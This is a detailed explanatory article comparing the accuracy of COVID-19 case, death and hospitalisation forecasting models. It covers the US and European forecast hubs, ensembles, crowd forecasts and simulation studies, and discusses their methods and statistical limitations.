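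The baseline's flat forecasts were also wrong in rising and falling phases, but they beat most teams' forecasts because their intervals were wider. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. For the last ensemble forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, reported case numbers in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, including one week.

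Some epidemiological models shared this failure. A model can include future behaviour in its equations but assume the wrong value for it. Three models in the study, all compartmental, assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period: CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, CU-select and UCLA-SuEIR. Only CU-select beat the baseline for both the states and the nation.

A model that performs poorly on average can also have a useful strength. Although Karlen-pypm overshot in the Delta wave, Ray recommends consulting it for the start of a new wave and the ensemble the rest of the time. This advice is hard to follow because an official has to decide whether a wave is starting before the data make it obvious.

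### Why different models led for cases and deaths

In a talk to public health officials in November 2021, Ray said that for a long time the Hub's best model for cases had been a machine-learning model (LNQ-ens1) and its best for deaths had been a compartmental one (UMass-MechBayes). He concluded that there is no reason to expect either approach to do better on a generic forecasting task. For scenario projections, he gave mechanistic models an advantage because they can include expert knowledge that a model can't learn from the available data.

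Forecasting deaths differs from forecasting cases mainly because deaths lag cases. Suppose that 1.5% of reported cases die, always three weeks after the report, and that a state has just reported 10,000, 12,000 and 14,400 cases in successive weeks. Deaths over the next three weeks will be 150, 180 and 216, whatever happens to infections from now on. If growth stops today, a forecaster who expected cases to keep rising by 20% a week will be 73% too high for cases in the third week but right for deaths. The death forecast will first be wrong in the fourth week, by 20%.

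The advantage is smaller in practice because real delays vary from person to person and the share of cases that end in death changes with testing, age and vaccination. Still, Lopez and colleagues think it helps explain why most death models beat their baseline and most case models didn't. They note that forecasts of hospitalizations in France, which also generally used local case reports as an input, did well too.

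The lag explains why death forecasts were more accurate, but not why a compartmental model did best. One possible reason is that a compartmental model has the delay between infection and death built in, so it needs little data to account for it. But an autoregression can also predict deaths from earlier cases. CMU-TimeSeries did this and scored 0.78, not far behind the leaders. For case forecasts, a machine-learning model may benefit from training on thousands of counties and combining many signals, including some that reflect testing and behaviour. But other machine-learning models could also do this, and some still did poorly. In Chharia and colleagues' comparison of case forecasts, OneQuietNight-ML and UpstateSU-GRU had larger errors than both simple benchmarks.

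Other models also ranked differently on deaths and cases, with no clear pattern by kind. Karlen-pypm was the second-best individual model for deaths, but it did worse than both of Chharia and colleagues' benchmarks on cases. The Army's USACE-ERDC_SEIR was second from last in the Hub's February 2021 ranking, yet had the second-lowest error of 51 models for cases. The studies used different measures and periods, so these positions are only roughly comparable. Still, one model did well on deaths and the other on cases, although both represent transmission. Ray's summary accurately describes two successful models, but it is not a general rule for which kind to choose for each task.

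### Pooling forecasts by kind

The result of comparing individual models can depend on one exceptional team. Taylor and Taylor reduced this problem by building three ensembles for every place and week, one from all the models, one from only the compartmental models and one from the rest. They scored the ensembles' forecasts of weekly deaths over 74 weeks ending in January 2022.

The table gives each ensemble's percentage improvement in WIS over a plain average of all the models. Negative numbers mean the ensemble did worse. The weighted average gives more weight to models with better past interval scores.

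| Places and method | All models | Compartmental only | Non-compartmental only |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and nation together: mean | 0 | 5.1 | −8.0 |
| States and nation together: median | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| States and nation together: weighted average | 3.8 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| National series: mean | 0 | −15.7 | −3.2 |
| National series: median | −1.9 | −13.7 | −2.3 |
| National series: weighted average | 6.0 | −3.7 | 2.8 |

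When each group's forecasts are combined by taking their mean, the compartmental group is 5.1% better than the average of all models across the 52 places, and the non-compartmental group is 8.0% worse. When the median is used instead, the gap shrinks from 13.1 points to 0.5, so the typical forecasts in the two groups were about equally good. The compartmental group barely changes, while the non-compartmental group improves by almost 12 points. A median largely ignores extreme forecasts, so most of the original gap must have come from a minority of non-compartmental forecasts that were far from the others.

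Forecasts of cumulative deaths show this even more clearly. The compartmental mean was 39.7% better than the mean of all models, and the non-compartmental mean was 27.3% worse. With medians, the improvement was 40.7% for the compartmental group and 41.1% for the non-compartmental group.

Taylor and Taylor suggest that sudden jumps in reported deaths may be partly responsible, because simple time-series models tend to treat them as real changes. They found such jumps in several states, including Oklahoma in April 2021 and Delaware that July. This would be a real weakness for an official who relied on just one such model, but an ensemble that uses the median mostly removes it.

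The median of all the models was the best of the three medians, at 6.6%, though a weighted average of compartmental models alone did slightly better, at 7.2%. The combined median may have beaten the other two because the two kinds of model make different errors that partly cancel, which would be a reason to include both in a hub. But it also drew on more models, and Taylor and Taylor found in an earlier study that accuracy improved with the number of models up to about twenty. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

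For the national total, the order of the two groups reverses. The mean of the compartmental models was 15.7% worse than the mean of all models, while the non-compartmental mean was 3.2% worse. Medians give a similar result (13.7% and 2.3% worse than the same benchmark), so outliers don't explain it. A large share of the compartmental models must have been wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors of this kind matter more in a national forecast. If a group of models is too low by 5 deaths in each of 50 states, and also has independent errors of about 20 deaths per state, the independent errors dominate in any one state. Across the nation, the shared errors add up to 250 deaths, while the independent ones largely cancel and come to about 140. Compartmental models might therefore be better in most states and worse for the country as a whole. But the national result could also be due to chance,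 because it rests on one series with only a few waves, and Taylor and Taylor don't report a significance test for the difference between groups.

Their design is a better way to compare groups than ranking individual models, but the groups are broad. The non-compartmental group includes neural networks and even agent-based models, so its results don't show how well statistical models did on their own.

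### A comparison wave by wave

Chharia and colleagues compared the four-week forecasts of their five categories of case models across four waves, from July 2020 to January 2022. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of a forecast's error as a percentage of the actual number of cases. For example, a forecast of 120,000 when 100,000 cases occur has an error of 20%. Their static benchmark assumes that cases stay at their latest level, and their linear benchmark extends the trend of the previous two weeks.

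| Wave | Static benchmark's error | Best model | Best model's error | Models that beat both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon | 14% | 4: 3 compartmental, 1 hybrid |
| September 2020–mid-February 2021 | 37% | IQVIA_ACOE-STAN | 5% | 13: 5 ensembles, 4 compartmental, 2 machine learning, 2 hybrid |
| Mid-February–July 2021 | 74% | USC-SI_kJalpha | 32% | 32: 12 compartmental, 8 ensembles, 5 other, 4 hybrid, 3 machine learning |
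| Late July 2021–mid-January 2022 | 47% | LANL-GrowthRate | 28% | 17: 7 ensembles, 6 compartmental, 2 hybrid, 1 machine learning, 1 other |

A different model won each wave, and the winners used different methods. Chharia and colleagues conclude that no modelling technique is inherently superior. The counts in the last column are consistent with that, but they aren't success rates. In the third wave, more compartmental models (12) than machine-learning models (three) beat both benchmarks, partly because more compartmental models took part.

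In the preprint's abstract, Chharia and colleagues write that over the whole period more than a third of models failed to beat the static benchmark and two-thirds failed to beat the linear one. The published abstract reverses these shares. The preprint's own chart of all 51 models supports the published order, with 29 models (57%) having larger errors than the static benchmark and 22 (43%) having larger errors than the linear one. The preprint's version can't be right, because the static benchmark had a smaller error than the linear one (48% against 54%), so every model that did worse than the linear benchmark also did worse than the static one. However, "two-thirds" and "one-third" are loose descriptions of 57% and 43%, and they exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks.

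The averages for each category are less reliable than the counts. Hybrid models had an average error of 1,421% in the third wave, even though four of them beat both benchmarks, whose errors were under 80%. One or more extremely inaccurate forecasts must have produced that average. Chharia and colleagues also report that the average error of "successful" compartmental models, those that beat a benchmark, rose from 31% in the first wave to 92% in the fourth. The 92% can't be an average of successful models, because the benchmarks' errors in that wave were 47% and 48%.

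Unequal participation is a larger problem. A model needed forecasts for only a quarter of the dates in a period to be included, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how hard those dates were to forecast. IQVIA_ACOE-STAN had the lowest error over the whole period, 5%, against 31% for the next model. But it forecast for only a short time and stopped after the second wave, and Chharia and colleagues acknowledge that cases did not change direction during that time. Microsoft-DeepSTIA did worse than both benchmarks in this study but better than the baseline in the one by Lopez and colleagues, who adjusted for missing forecasts and scored the full set of quantiles.

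Percentage error also favours low forecasts. If 100,000 cases occur, a forecast three times too high (300,000) has an error of 200%, while one three times too low (about 33,000) has an error of 67%. The error of a low forecast can't exceed 100% unless the forecast is negative. A model that tends to overshoot at peaks will therefore do badly on this measure, even if it gives better warning of a new wave.

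The five versions of the Columbia University model, which make different assumptions about contact rates, are the closest thing in the chart to a controlled experiment. The low-transmission version, the version with no change in contacts and the team's preferred version all beat both benchmarks. The middle scenario beat only the linear benchmark, and the high-transmission version did worse than both. The measure favors low forecasts, which may have contributed to that order. Even so, changing one assumption about the coming weeks moved the same compartmental model from the top fifth of the 51 models to the bottom half.

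## Comparisons in the European Hub that adjust for difficulty

The US rankings partly reflect which forecasts each team chose to make. This problem is larger in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries. Each week, teams could forecast cases and deaths in every country at four horizons, which Sherratt and colleagues count as 256 possible targets. Teams could forecast any number of these, and some forecast for only one country.

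### Confounding by choice of target

If teams that use one kind of model tend to pick harder countries or weeks, that kind will look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding. In this invented example, lower scores are better:

| | Average score in calm weeks | Average score in surges | Share of forecasts made in surges | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic models | 0.09 | 0.36 | 70% | 0.28 |
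| Statistical models | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.16 |

The mechanistic models have 10% less error in both calm weeks and surges, but their raw average error is about 75% higher because they made most of their forecasts when forecasting was hard.

Participation in the European Hub was similarly uneven. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied five countries that had many models and found that teams submitted more forecasts in the summer and autumn of 2021 than at other times. Germany and Poland generally received the most. Models forecasting deaths that had worse recent scores were slightly more likely to be missing the following week.

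Relative WIS partly corrects for differences in difficulty, but it relies on forecasts that models have in common, and a model that covers only France has none in common with one that covers only Poland. A regression can still compare the two indirectly, using the scores of models that forecast both countries to estimate how much harder one country was to forecast than the other.

### How the regression works

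Sherratt and several of the same collaborators took this approach in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025). They analysed 181,851 predictions from 47 models, made between 8 March 2021 and 10 March 2023. Their outcome variable was each forecast's WIS on the log scale. Bosse (2024) notes in his doctoral thesis that this scale can even out the variance of the scores, which is convenient in a regression.

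The regression is a generalised additive mixed model. "Additive" means that it predicts a score by adding up separate contributions, some of which can be curves instead of straight lines. "Mixed" means that it combines ordinary (fixed) effects with random effects, a set of adjustments that the model assumes come from a common distribution. "Generalised" means that the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. In outline:

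predicted score = overall average + kind of model + one country or several + horizon + epidemic situation + country over time + individual model

The contributions work as follows:

- **Kind of model.** The differences between the study's five classes, which include mechanistic, semi-mechanistic and statistical models, are the main result.
- **One country or several.** This term compares models built for a single country with those that forecast for many.
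- **Horizon.** Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a team shouldn't get credit for forecasting only one week ahead.
- **Epidemic situation.** An earlier draft used the level and trend of incidence. If the trend enters as a curve, weekly growth of 40% doesn't have to make forecasting exactly twice as hard as growth of 20%.
- **Country over time.** Some difficulties belong to a place and a period, such as a backlog of reports, and affect everyone forecasting there.
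- **Individual model.** Each model has its own adjustment, a random effect, for being better or worse than others of its kind.

The regression estimates all of these terms together, so the term for kind of model gives the average difference between, for example, mechanistic and statistical models that forecast under similar conditions. In the invented example, the regression would attribute most of the raw gap to the surges and estimate a small advantage for the mechanistic models.

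### What remained after adjustment

The kinds of model appeared to differ in accuracy before adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers found little systematic difference afterward. Models for a single country did better than models for several, though the researchers call this a weak signal. The regression left substantial variation in performance unexplained.

In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an early draft, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues compared 39 models of deaths and found little difference between kinds of model. No kind consistently beat a median ensemble of all the models. The performance of mechanistic models varied most, from better than the ensemble to as much as three times worse. The US death forecasts showed a similarly wide range.

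A later draft abstract, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy* by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, reported that statistical models performed slightly better than the other kinds at forecasting deaths, but with widely overlapping confidence intervals. This is a poor reason to prefer statistical models, because intervals that overlap so much are also compatible with another kind being slightly better.

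### Whether 47 models are enough

The study has almost 3,900 forecasts per model on average, but this number is a poor guide to how precisely it can compare kinds of model. If one team's SEIR model has a badly chosen infectious period, thousands of its forecasts may be wrong for the same reason. Those forecasts are good evidence about that model but only one example of how mechanistic models perform. The study includes a random effect for each model to account for this.

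According to the change log for the early draft, when Sherratt and Grah's team removed the random effect and included forecasts made around anomalous data, the difference between single-country and multi-country models had a p-value of 0.02. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were none.) With the random effect, the same data showed no effect of model type or number of countries. The apparent significance came from treating repeated forecasts by the same models as independent.

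A rough calculation suggests how large a difference the study could have detected. Suppose that there are 15 models of each of two kinds, and that models of the same kind vary in skill with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, so that a fairly poor one has about 35% more error than is typical. This is not an extreme assumption. UMass-MechBayes and PSI-DRAFT, both built on SEIR equations, had relative WIS of 0.63 and 1.51 for US deaths. The standard error of the difference between the two kinds is then

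0.3 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.11

If the two kinds of model had the same average score, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 19% less error to 24% more. A true advantage of 10% would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take around 127 models of each kind, more than the 110 models in total that the US Hub had attracted by May 2022.

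The European result is therefore good evidence that none of the main kinds of model has a large average advantage, but weak evidence against a small one. A small advantage could still matter to a health agency that had to choose one model, but models of the same kind differ so much that the agency would have trouble picking a good one by kind alone.

An average can also hide differences that depend on the situation. If mechanistic models did better while an epidemic was growing and statistical models did better when it was flat, the two could perform equally well overall. To detect this, the regression would need interaction terms, which let the effect of model type vary with the phase of the epidemic. The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment for interactions and confounders was probably incomplete.

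The labels may also have blurred real differences. In her doctoral thesis, *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support*, Sherratt (2024) explains that the Hub had only authors' names and short, voluntary descriptions of methods. This left the models essentially "black boxes", so the team could test only two simplified features of each one. If a study puts some semi-mechanistic models in the statistical class, or keeps a model in its original class after a rewrite, the class averages will usually move closer together.

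### Why single-country models might do better

A team that works on one country can tune its model to that country's data. It may also know when a holiday will delay reports or when testing rules are about to change. Teams covering 32 countries can rarely follow each one that closely.

In their 2023 evaluation of the European Hub, Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around anomalous data (heavily revised figures). For the later study of methods, the researchers put these forecasts back, which added 9,864 scores to the existing 78,277. They reasoned that anomalies are where local knowledge should help, and that removing them would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Including the anomalous weeks lowered the p-value from 0.39 to 0.02 in the regression with no random effects.

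This is only weak evidence that local teams handle unusual data better, because the lower p-value comes from the version of the regression that overstates the evidence. Single-country teams may also differ in other ways, such as having more time for each forecast. The early draft therefore included a second measure, whether a team's institution was in the country it forecast, as a proxy for local adaptation.

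*Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* provides a loose parallel. It compares forecasts for 173 local healthcare areas with forecasts for their states. Among the larger areas, local forecasting tended to help most where an area held a small share of its state's population, especially if it was highly urban. The parallel is loose because the study measures the benefit of forecasting for a smaller place, and a model for all of France isn't local in that sense.

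### Ensembles of one kind and of several

Even if no kind of model is better on its own, combining different kinds might produce a better ensemble. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, the error-ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995. For a plain average of several forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

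The last term is the "ambiguity", a measure of disagreement. Suppose that 100 people die in a week, and compare two pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Average squared error | Ambiguity | Combined forecast | Its squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 130 | 500 | 100 | 120 | 400 |
| 90 and 130 | 500 | 400 | 110 | 100 |

In both pairs, one forecast is wrong by 10 deaths and the other by 30, but the second pair makes a better ensemble because its errors are on opposite sides of the outcome and partly cancel. If compartmental and statistical models tend to make different mistakes, mixing them should have the same effect.

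Becker and colleagues tested this with forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France from March 2021 to March 2022. For each country, and separately for cases and deaths, they took the models that had submitted in at least half of the weeks. They built every possible ensemble of two or more of these models and kept those whose members were all present together at least half of the time. They combined the forecasts in each ensemble by taking the median and scored the result against a median of all the available models. They labelled each ensemble as single-kind (all mechanistic, all semi-mechanistic or all statistical) or mixed.

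Ensembles that mixed kinds of model had no clear advantage over those built from a single kind, and the two groups had similar ranges of scores. Becker and colleagues also measured diversity directly, as the distance between members' predictions, and found that it had no clear relationship with accuracy.

The number of models in an ensemble mattered more. Performance generally improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, and ensembles of four or more beat the naive baseline with few exceptions. Choosing the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks did not consistently improve performance. Becker and colleagues advise organizers to gather around four to six models and take their unweighted median.

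The comparison of kinds is the weakest part of the study because there were so few single-kind ensembles. Suppose a country has ten eligible models: four mechanistic, three semi-mechanistic and three statistical. They can form 120 ensembles of three, but only six contain a single kind of model. Becker and colleagues plotted the comparison only where they had at least ten ensembles of each type, which would exclude this example. The single-kind ensembles also overlap. Each of the four mechanistic models appears in three of the four all-mechanistic trios, so one very good or very bad model can decide the result for its kind.

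Mixing kinds might also bring little benefit even in a larger sample. Under the formula, disagreement helps only if the individual forecasts stay equally accurate, and an unusual forecast is often a worse one. The formula is also exact only for the squared error of a mean, not for the WIS of a median. Finally, the labels may be a poor guide to which models make different mistakes. An SEIR model with constant transmission and an autoregression with persistent growth will both overshoot at a peak, while two SEIR models can disagree widely if only one assumes that people will become more cautious.

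An experiment in Sherratt's thesis supports this last point. Her team noticed that the Hub's ensemble reacted slowly but accurately when an epidemic was levelling off, so they built a simple model to imitate this. In the model, growth fades towards zero, and fades faster when it starts out high. Its forecasts behaved much like the ensemble's, although they were more uncertain and did worse around peaks. The variety of equations inside the ensemble may therefore not have had much effect on its forecasts.

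### How much depends on the forecaster's judgement

Adjusting for country, week and horizon doesn't account for differences in skill between the teams that ran the models. Modellers choose the assumptions, change them when the output looks wrong and sometimes correct the forecast itself. If the more skilful teams happened to prefer one kind of model, that kind would score well even if its equations were no better than the others.

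*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* gives some idea of how well judgement alone can forecast. From October 2020 to March 2021, Bosse and colleagues asked people to forecast cases and deaths in a web application. Participants set a median and a range but did not have to use a model, and the researchers averaged their answers into a "crowd forecast". The researchers also ran two semi-mechanistic models, whose output they deliberately did not adjust by hand. The renewal model forecast cases from past cases and deaths from past deaths. The convolution model forecast deaths from reported cases, using the share of cases that end in death and the usual delay between case report and death.

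The table shows each method's WIS two weeks ahead, divided by that of an ensemble of the other teams' models in the German and Polish Forecast Hub. (The reference here is that ensemble and not the naive baseline, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that a forecast was useless.)

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | Not used | 1.22 |
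| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |

For cases, the crowd beat both the renewal model and the ensemble at every horizon. For example, none of the forecasts anticipated Germany's November 2020 peak, but the human forecasters adapted fastest. The renewal model overshot most because it continued the recent exponential growth. The human forecasters may have known that the government had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and that stricter criteria for testing followed on 11 November, neither of which was an input to the renewal model.

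However, the crowd was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained only 55% of case outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. It also did worse than the ensemble on deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may be good at foreseeing changes that are hard to model but struggle to work out how deaths will follow from cases. The convolution model calculates that relationship, and it beat the crowd at short horizons. It fell behind at three and four weeks because it depended increasingly on the renewal model's case forecasts.

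The experiment had 32 participants, but the median number for any one forecast was six, and most people took part only once. The only two who forecast every week were also co-authors of the paper. Some of the crowd's lead over the renewal model must come from comparing an average of several people's forecasts with a single model, but that can't explain all of it, since the crowd also beat an ensemble that had five members on average. Bosse and colleagues recruited mostly within a centre for disease modelling, so the experiment comes close to measuring how well modellers forecast without their models.

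The same team built the two semi-mechanistic models with the same software, but the renewal model's error for deaths was 47% higher than the convolution model's. The main difference between the models was whether they used past cases as an input. Classifying models only by structure would put both in the same class and leave the difference in error unexplained.

Adding the renewal model generally made the ensemble's death forecasts worse, while adding the convolution model would have improved them at every horizon, even though the convolution model was less accurate than the ensemble. A model can improve a median ensemble if it differs from the other forecasts in the right direction, even if by too much. When Bosse and colleagues used a mean instead, the benefit mostly disappeared. The Hub never included the convolution model in its official ensemble because it considered the model too similar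 to the renewal model.

None of this measures how much judgement contributed to any other team's score. Researchers would need each team's forecast from before and after anyone adjusted it, but the hubs collected only the submitted version.

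## Tests on equal data and over longer horizons

Researchers can separate the effect of a method from the effect of the team using it by running several kinds of model themselves, on the same data and under the same rules. The tests described here did this retrospectively, so they lack the safeguards of the Hub's live record.

### Renewal and time-series models in six states

Banholzer and colleagues forecast cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. For every Sunday from March 2020 to March 2021, they fitted five models to the previous eight weeks of data and forecast the next two weeks. Two of the models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, use the renewal equation and published estimates of the generation interval. The other three are general-purpose statistical models that contain no information about the disease:

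- SARIMA is a seasonal autoregression.
- Prophet, an open-source forecasting program, fits straight lines to log cases and lets the slope change from time to time.
- A Gaussian process treats log cases as a smooth random curve on which nearby days have similar values.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is much like the WIS but uses the whole forecast distribution instead of a set of quantiles. They calculated it on the log scale from weekly totals.

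The five models scored about the same one week ahead, but differed more clearly at two weeks. The Gaussian process, a statistical model, was best at two weeks, and Prophet, also statistical, was worst. SARIMA and the two renewal models came in between. The Gaussian process had the best score in all six states, but its two-week lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant.

The Gaussian process did particularly well when cases were falling, because it anticipated peaks sooner. Its equations may explain why. The model adds together a slow trend, a weekly cycle and a short-range component. In the short-range component, the correlation between values d days apart is exp(−d²/98), which is 0.61 at seven days and 0.14 at fourteen. If this component captures a recent surge, the surge should mostly fade from the forecast by the end of the second week. Prophet instead extends its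 latest slope, so a recent rise continues in its forecast without fading.

This tendency helped Prophet when Banholzer and colleagues also measured how well each model warned of "hotspots", weeks in which cases rose by more than 25%. Prophet, which had the worst average score, was the best at this, followed by the Gaussian process and SARIMA. The renewal models did worse.

Banholzer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how the disease spreads did not improve short-term forecasts of cases. Their results support this for renewal models over a two-week horizon, but they did not test a full compartmental model. They also used data as revised by January 2022 and picked each model's best settings after seeing the scores, although the settings made little difference.

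### A small autoregression against the Hub

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used an even simpler statistical model. It predicts each quantile of the future case rate from three past rates:

quantile = a + b₀ × current rate + b₁ × rate 7 days ago + b₂ × rate 14 days ago

Each rate is a seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people. The program estimates the four coefficients separately for each of seven quantile levels and each horizon from 7 to 21 days. It uses the latest 21 days of data from 306 hospital referral regions (groups of counties that share major hospitals), or 6,426 rows in total. Every region gets the same coefficients. Training minimizes the same loss that makes up the WIS, the measure used to score the model.

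For each forecast date from June to December 2020, McDonald and colleagues trained an autoregression on the case data available that day. On average, it beat the kind of baseline the Hub uses. The best versions, which had extra data, had about 20% less error than the baseline at short horizons and about 10% less at three weeks.

When a reviewer asked why McDonald and colleagues had not started from an SIR model or something more complex, they retrained the autoregression on state-level data and compared it with the Hub's case forecasts, using only places, dates and horizons that all the models shared. The autoregression was competitive with the top models and beat the Hub's ensemble at the shorter horizons. This is good evidence that a case forecaster did not need transmission equations to do well in 2020. The forecasts were made retrospectively, but the researchers limited the scope for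 hindsight by leaving out refinements such as outlier correction and a search for the best number of past values.

They then kept the method the same and added one extra data source at a time. The five sources were three measures of doctor visits from insurance claims, a survey asking people whether they knew anyone who was ill, and Google searches about loss of smell or taste. Each generally improved the regional forecasts, but only modestly. When the researchers replaced the extra data with values from randomly chosen places and dates, the improvement disappeared, so it must have come from information in the original data.

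The extra data helped most when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google search data improved the average forecast while cases were rising. That result is probably too favourable, because the test used the final values with no delay, whereas Google published the series at least a week late in 2020.

McDonald and colleagues also repeated the whole test with fully revised data. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher with the data available at the time than with the revised data, and the models' ranking also differed. Two similar measures of doctor visits performed almost equally well with revised data, but one was clearly worse with the earlier data because its early figures were revised more. Giving every model the same revised data, as Banholzer and colleagues did, may therefore not benefit them all equally.

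### Fourteen models on simulated epidemics

Because real data contain only a few COVID-19 waves, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 epidemics for *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They used Covasim, an agent-based model that follows infections among a million simulated people. They set each of four disease characteristics, such as the chance that a symptomatic case becomes severe, to half, equal to or double its usual value, which gave 81 combinations. They ran each combination with four patterns of mobility: constant, seasonal, sudden lockdowns and real Swedish data.

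Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days later. Seven were compartmental and seven were not. Béchade and colleagues ranked them on each forecast, with 0 for the best and 1 for the worst, and left out dates with fewer than ten people in hospital. Results for half of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Method | Average WIS rank, 7 days | Average WIS rank, 14 days | Average error, 7 days | Average error, 14 days |
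|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | Autoregression with infections and mobility | 0.26 | 0.29 | 31% | 110% |
| ARIMA | Autoregression | 0.31 | 0.36 | 32% | 135% |
| SIRH3 | Compartmental | 0.36 | 0.35 | 24% | 47% |
| SEIR-Mob | Compartmental with mobility | 0.38 | 0.37 | 21% | 41% |
| Linear regression | Autoregression on the last 20 days | 0.47 | 0.57 | 76% | 545% |
| Exponential | Fitted growth curve | 0.55 | 0.54 | 17% | 39% |
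| Moving average | Average of the last week, carried forward | 0.62 | 0.56 | 55% | 100% |

(The percentage errors leave out the worst 5% of each model's forecasts.)

Every model was the best on some forecasts and the worst on others. VAR usually ranked near the top, but occasional large errors raised its average error to 110% at two weeks. The exponential curve had the lowest percentage error at both horizons but a poor WIS rank, because its intervals were sometimes far too wide.

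The ranking also depended on the phase of the epidemic. For two-week forecasts, VAR did very well when Rt was above 1.2, but six models beat it when Rt was between 0.5 and 0.8. SEIR-Mob was best when Rt was below 0.5, while seven models beat it when Rt was between 1.2 and 3.

When the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days, all four autoregressions fell in the rankings and all seven compartmental models rose. Béchade and colleagues see this as support for the idea that transmission equations help at longer range. But ranks are relative, so some models had to rise when the autoregressions fell. The moving average, which contains no epidemiology, improved its WIS rank by 0.06, more than any compartmental model did. The percentage errors are better evidence, since they at most roughly doubled for six of the seven compartmental models but more than tripled for all the autoregressions.

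A simulator like Covasim should favour compartmental models. Its simulated people catch the disease and recover, and the supply of susceptible people runs down, much as the SIR equations describe. It also scales the chance of transmission by mobility, and SEIR-Mob has almost the same rule built in (β = a + b × mobility). Some of the compartmental models even received the simulator's true average recovery times, but this helped little. With both recovery times fixed at their true values, the basic compartmental model ranked slightly better on WIS at 14 days than a version that estimated them (0.44 against 0.46), but worse on the error of its central forecasts.

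The simulation helps some statistical models too. VAR received daily counts of new infections, an early signal of hospital numbers, with no delay or reporting errors. Its accuracy fell when the researchers delayed those counts or added noise. SEIR-Mob was less sensitive to delays and didn't use the counts. Neither kind of model had to account for people becoming more careful as hospitals filled, because each mobility pattern was fixed in advance.

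The researchers also tested the models on 2020 hospital data from Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States. VAR lost its lead, and most models had middling ranks. Of the 13 models other than the moving average, only SIRH2, a compartmental model, had a lower percentage error than the moving average two weeks ahead (31% against 38%). With five countries and a forecast every 20 days, each model made fewer than 100 forecasts at each horizon, so SIRH2's lead is weak evidence for its method. The ranking changed substantially between simulated and real data, which is a good reason not to choose a model on simulations alone.

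### Adding susceptible depletion to a statistical model

A cleaner test of epidemiological knowledge is to add one piece of it to a model and change nothing else. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, did this with the gradual loss of susceptible people. They take any model's forecast and multiply it by

exp(−θ × the sum of the forecasts up to that date)

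where θ is a single number chosen to reduce the errors of past forecasts. Large forecasts shrink most, so growth can't continue forever. In the worked example of 20% weekly growth, the original forecasts were 1,728, 2,074, 2,488 and 2,986 cases. If θ is 0.00005, they become about 1,585, 1,715, 1,817 and 1,878. The first week's forecast falls by 8% and the fourth by 37%.

The researchers applied this to three statistical models of US hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023. The models were an ARIMA, Holt-Winters (which extends a smoothed level and trend) and a spline (a flexible fitted curve). The table shows how much the adjustment reduced the average absolute error:

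| Model | All forecasts | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead | First Omicron wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Spline | 8.2% | −2.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |

The benefit was larger for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead, and it came almost entirely around peaks. The same adjustment improved the Hub ensemble's forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

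It is less certain that susceptible depletion was the reason. The adjustment can only lower a forecast, and it does so more at longer horizons, so it would also help a model that overshot because people changed their behaviour. Comparing it with a rule that only made growth fade would help separate the two explanations. The method also has to learn from past data. In a simulated two-wave epidemic, θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the adjustment gave no early warning of the first peak.

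### Death forecasts up to 14 weeks ahead

Some teams forecast deaths well beyond the four weeks that the Hub's ensemble covered. Rahmandad and colleagues used these forecasts to study how the accuracy of each kind of model changed over longer horizons. They collected 490,210 central forecasts of weekly deaths, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead.

A separate regression for each horizon models the logarithm of the absolute error per head of population. It compares forecasts for the same place and date, and includes a constant model that carries the last weekly count forward. The main categories are non-mechanistic models, compartmental models with state resetting, and compartmental models without it. State resetting means matching the simulated epidemic to recent data before forecasting.

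The appendix, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, gives the coefficients. Converted to percentages, they show how each group's typical error differed from the constant model's:

| Weeks ahead | Non-mechanistic | Compartmental, no resetting | Compartmental, with resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15% | +25% | +6% |
| 2 | +4% | +10% | −7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | −16% |
| 6 | −3% | −6% | −17% |
| 8 | +3% | −2% | −22% |
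| 10 | +11% | −6% | −16% |
| 12 | +9% | −1% | −12% |
| 14 | +16% | +8% | −14% |

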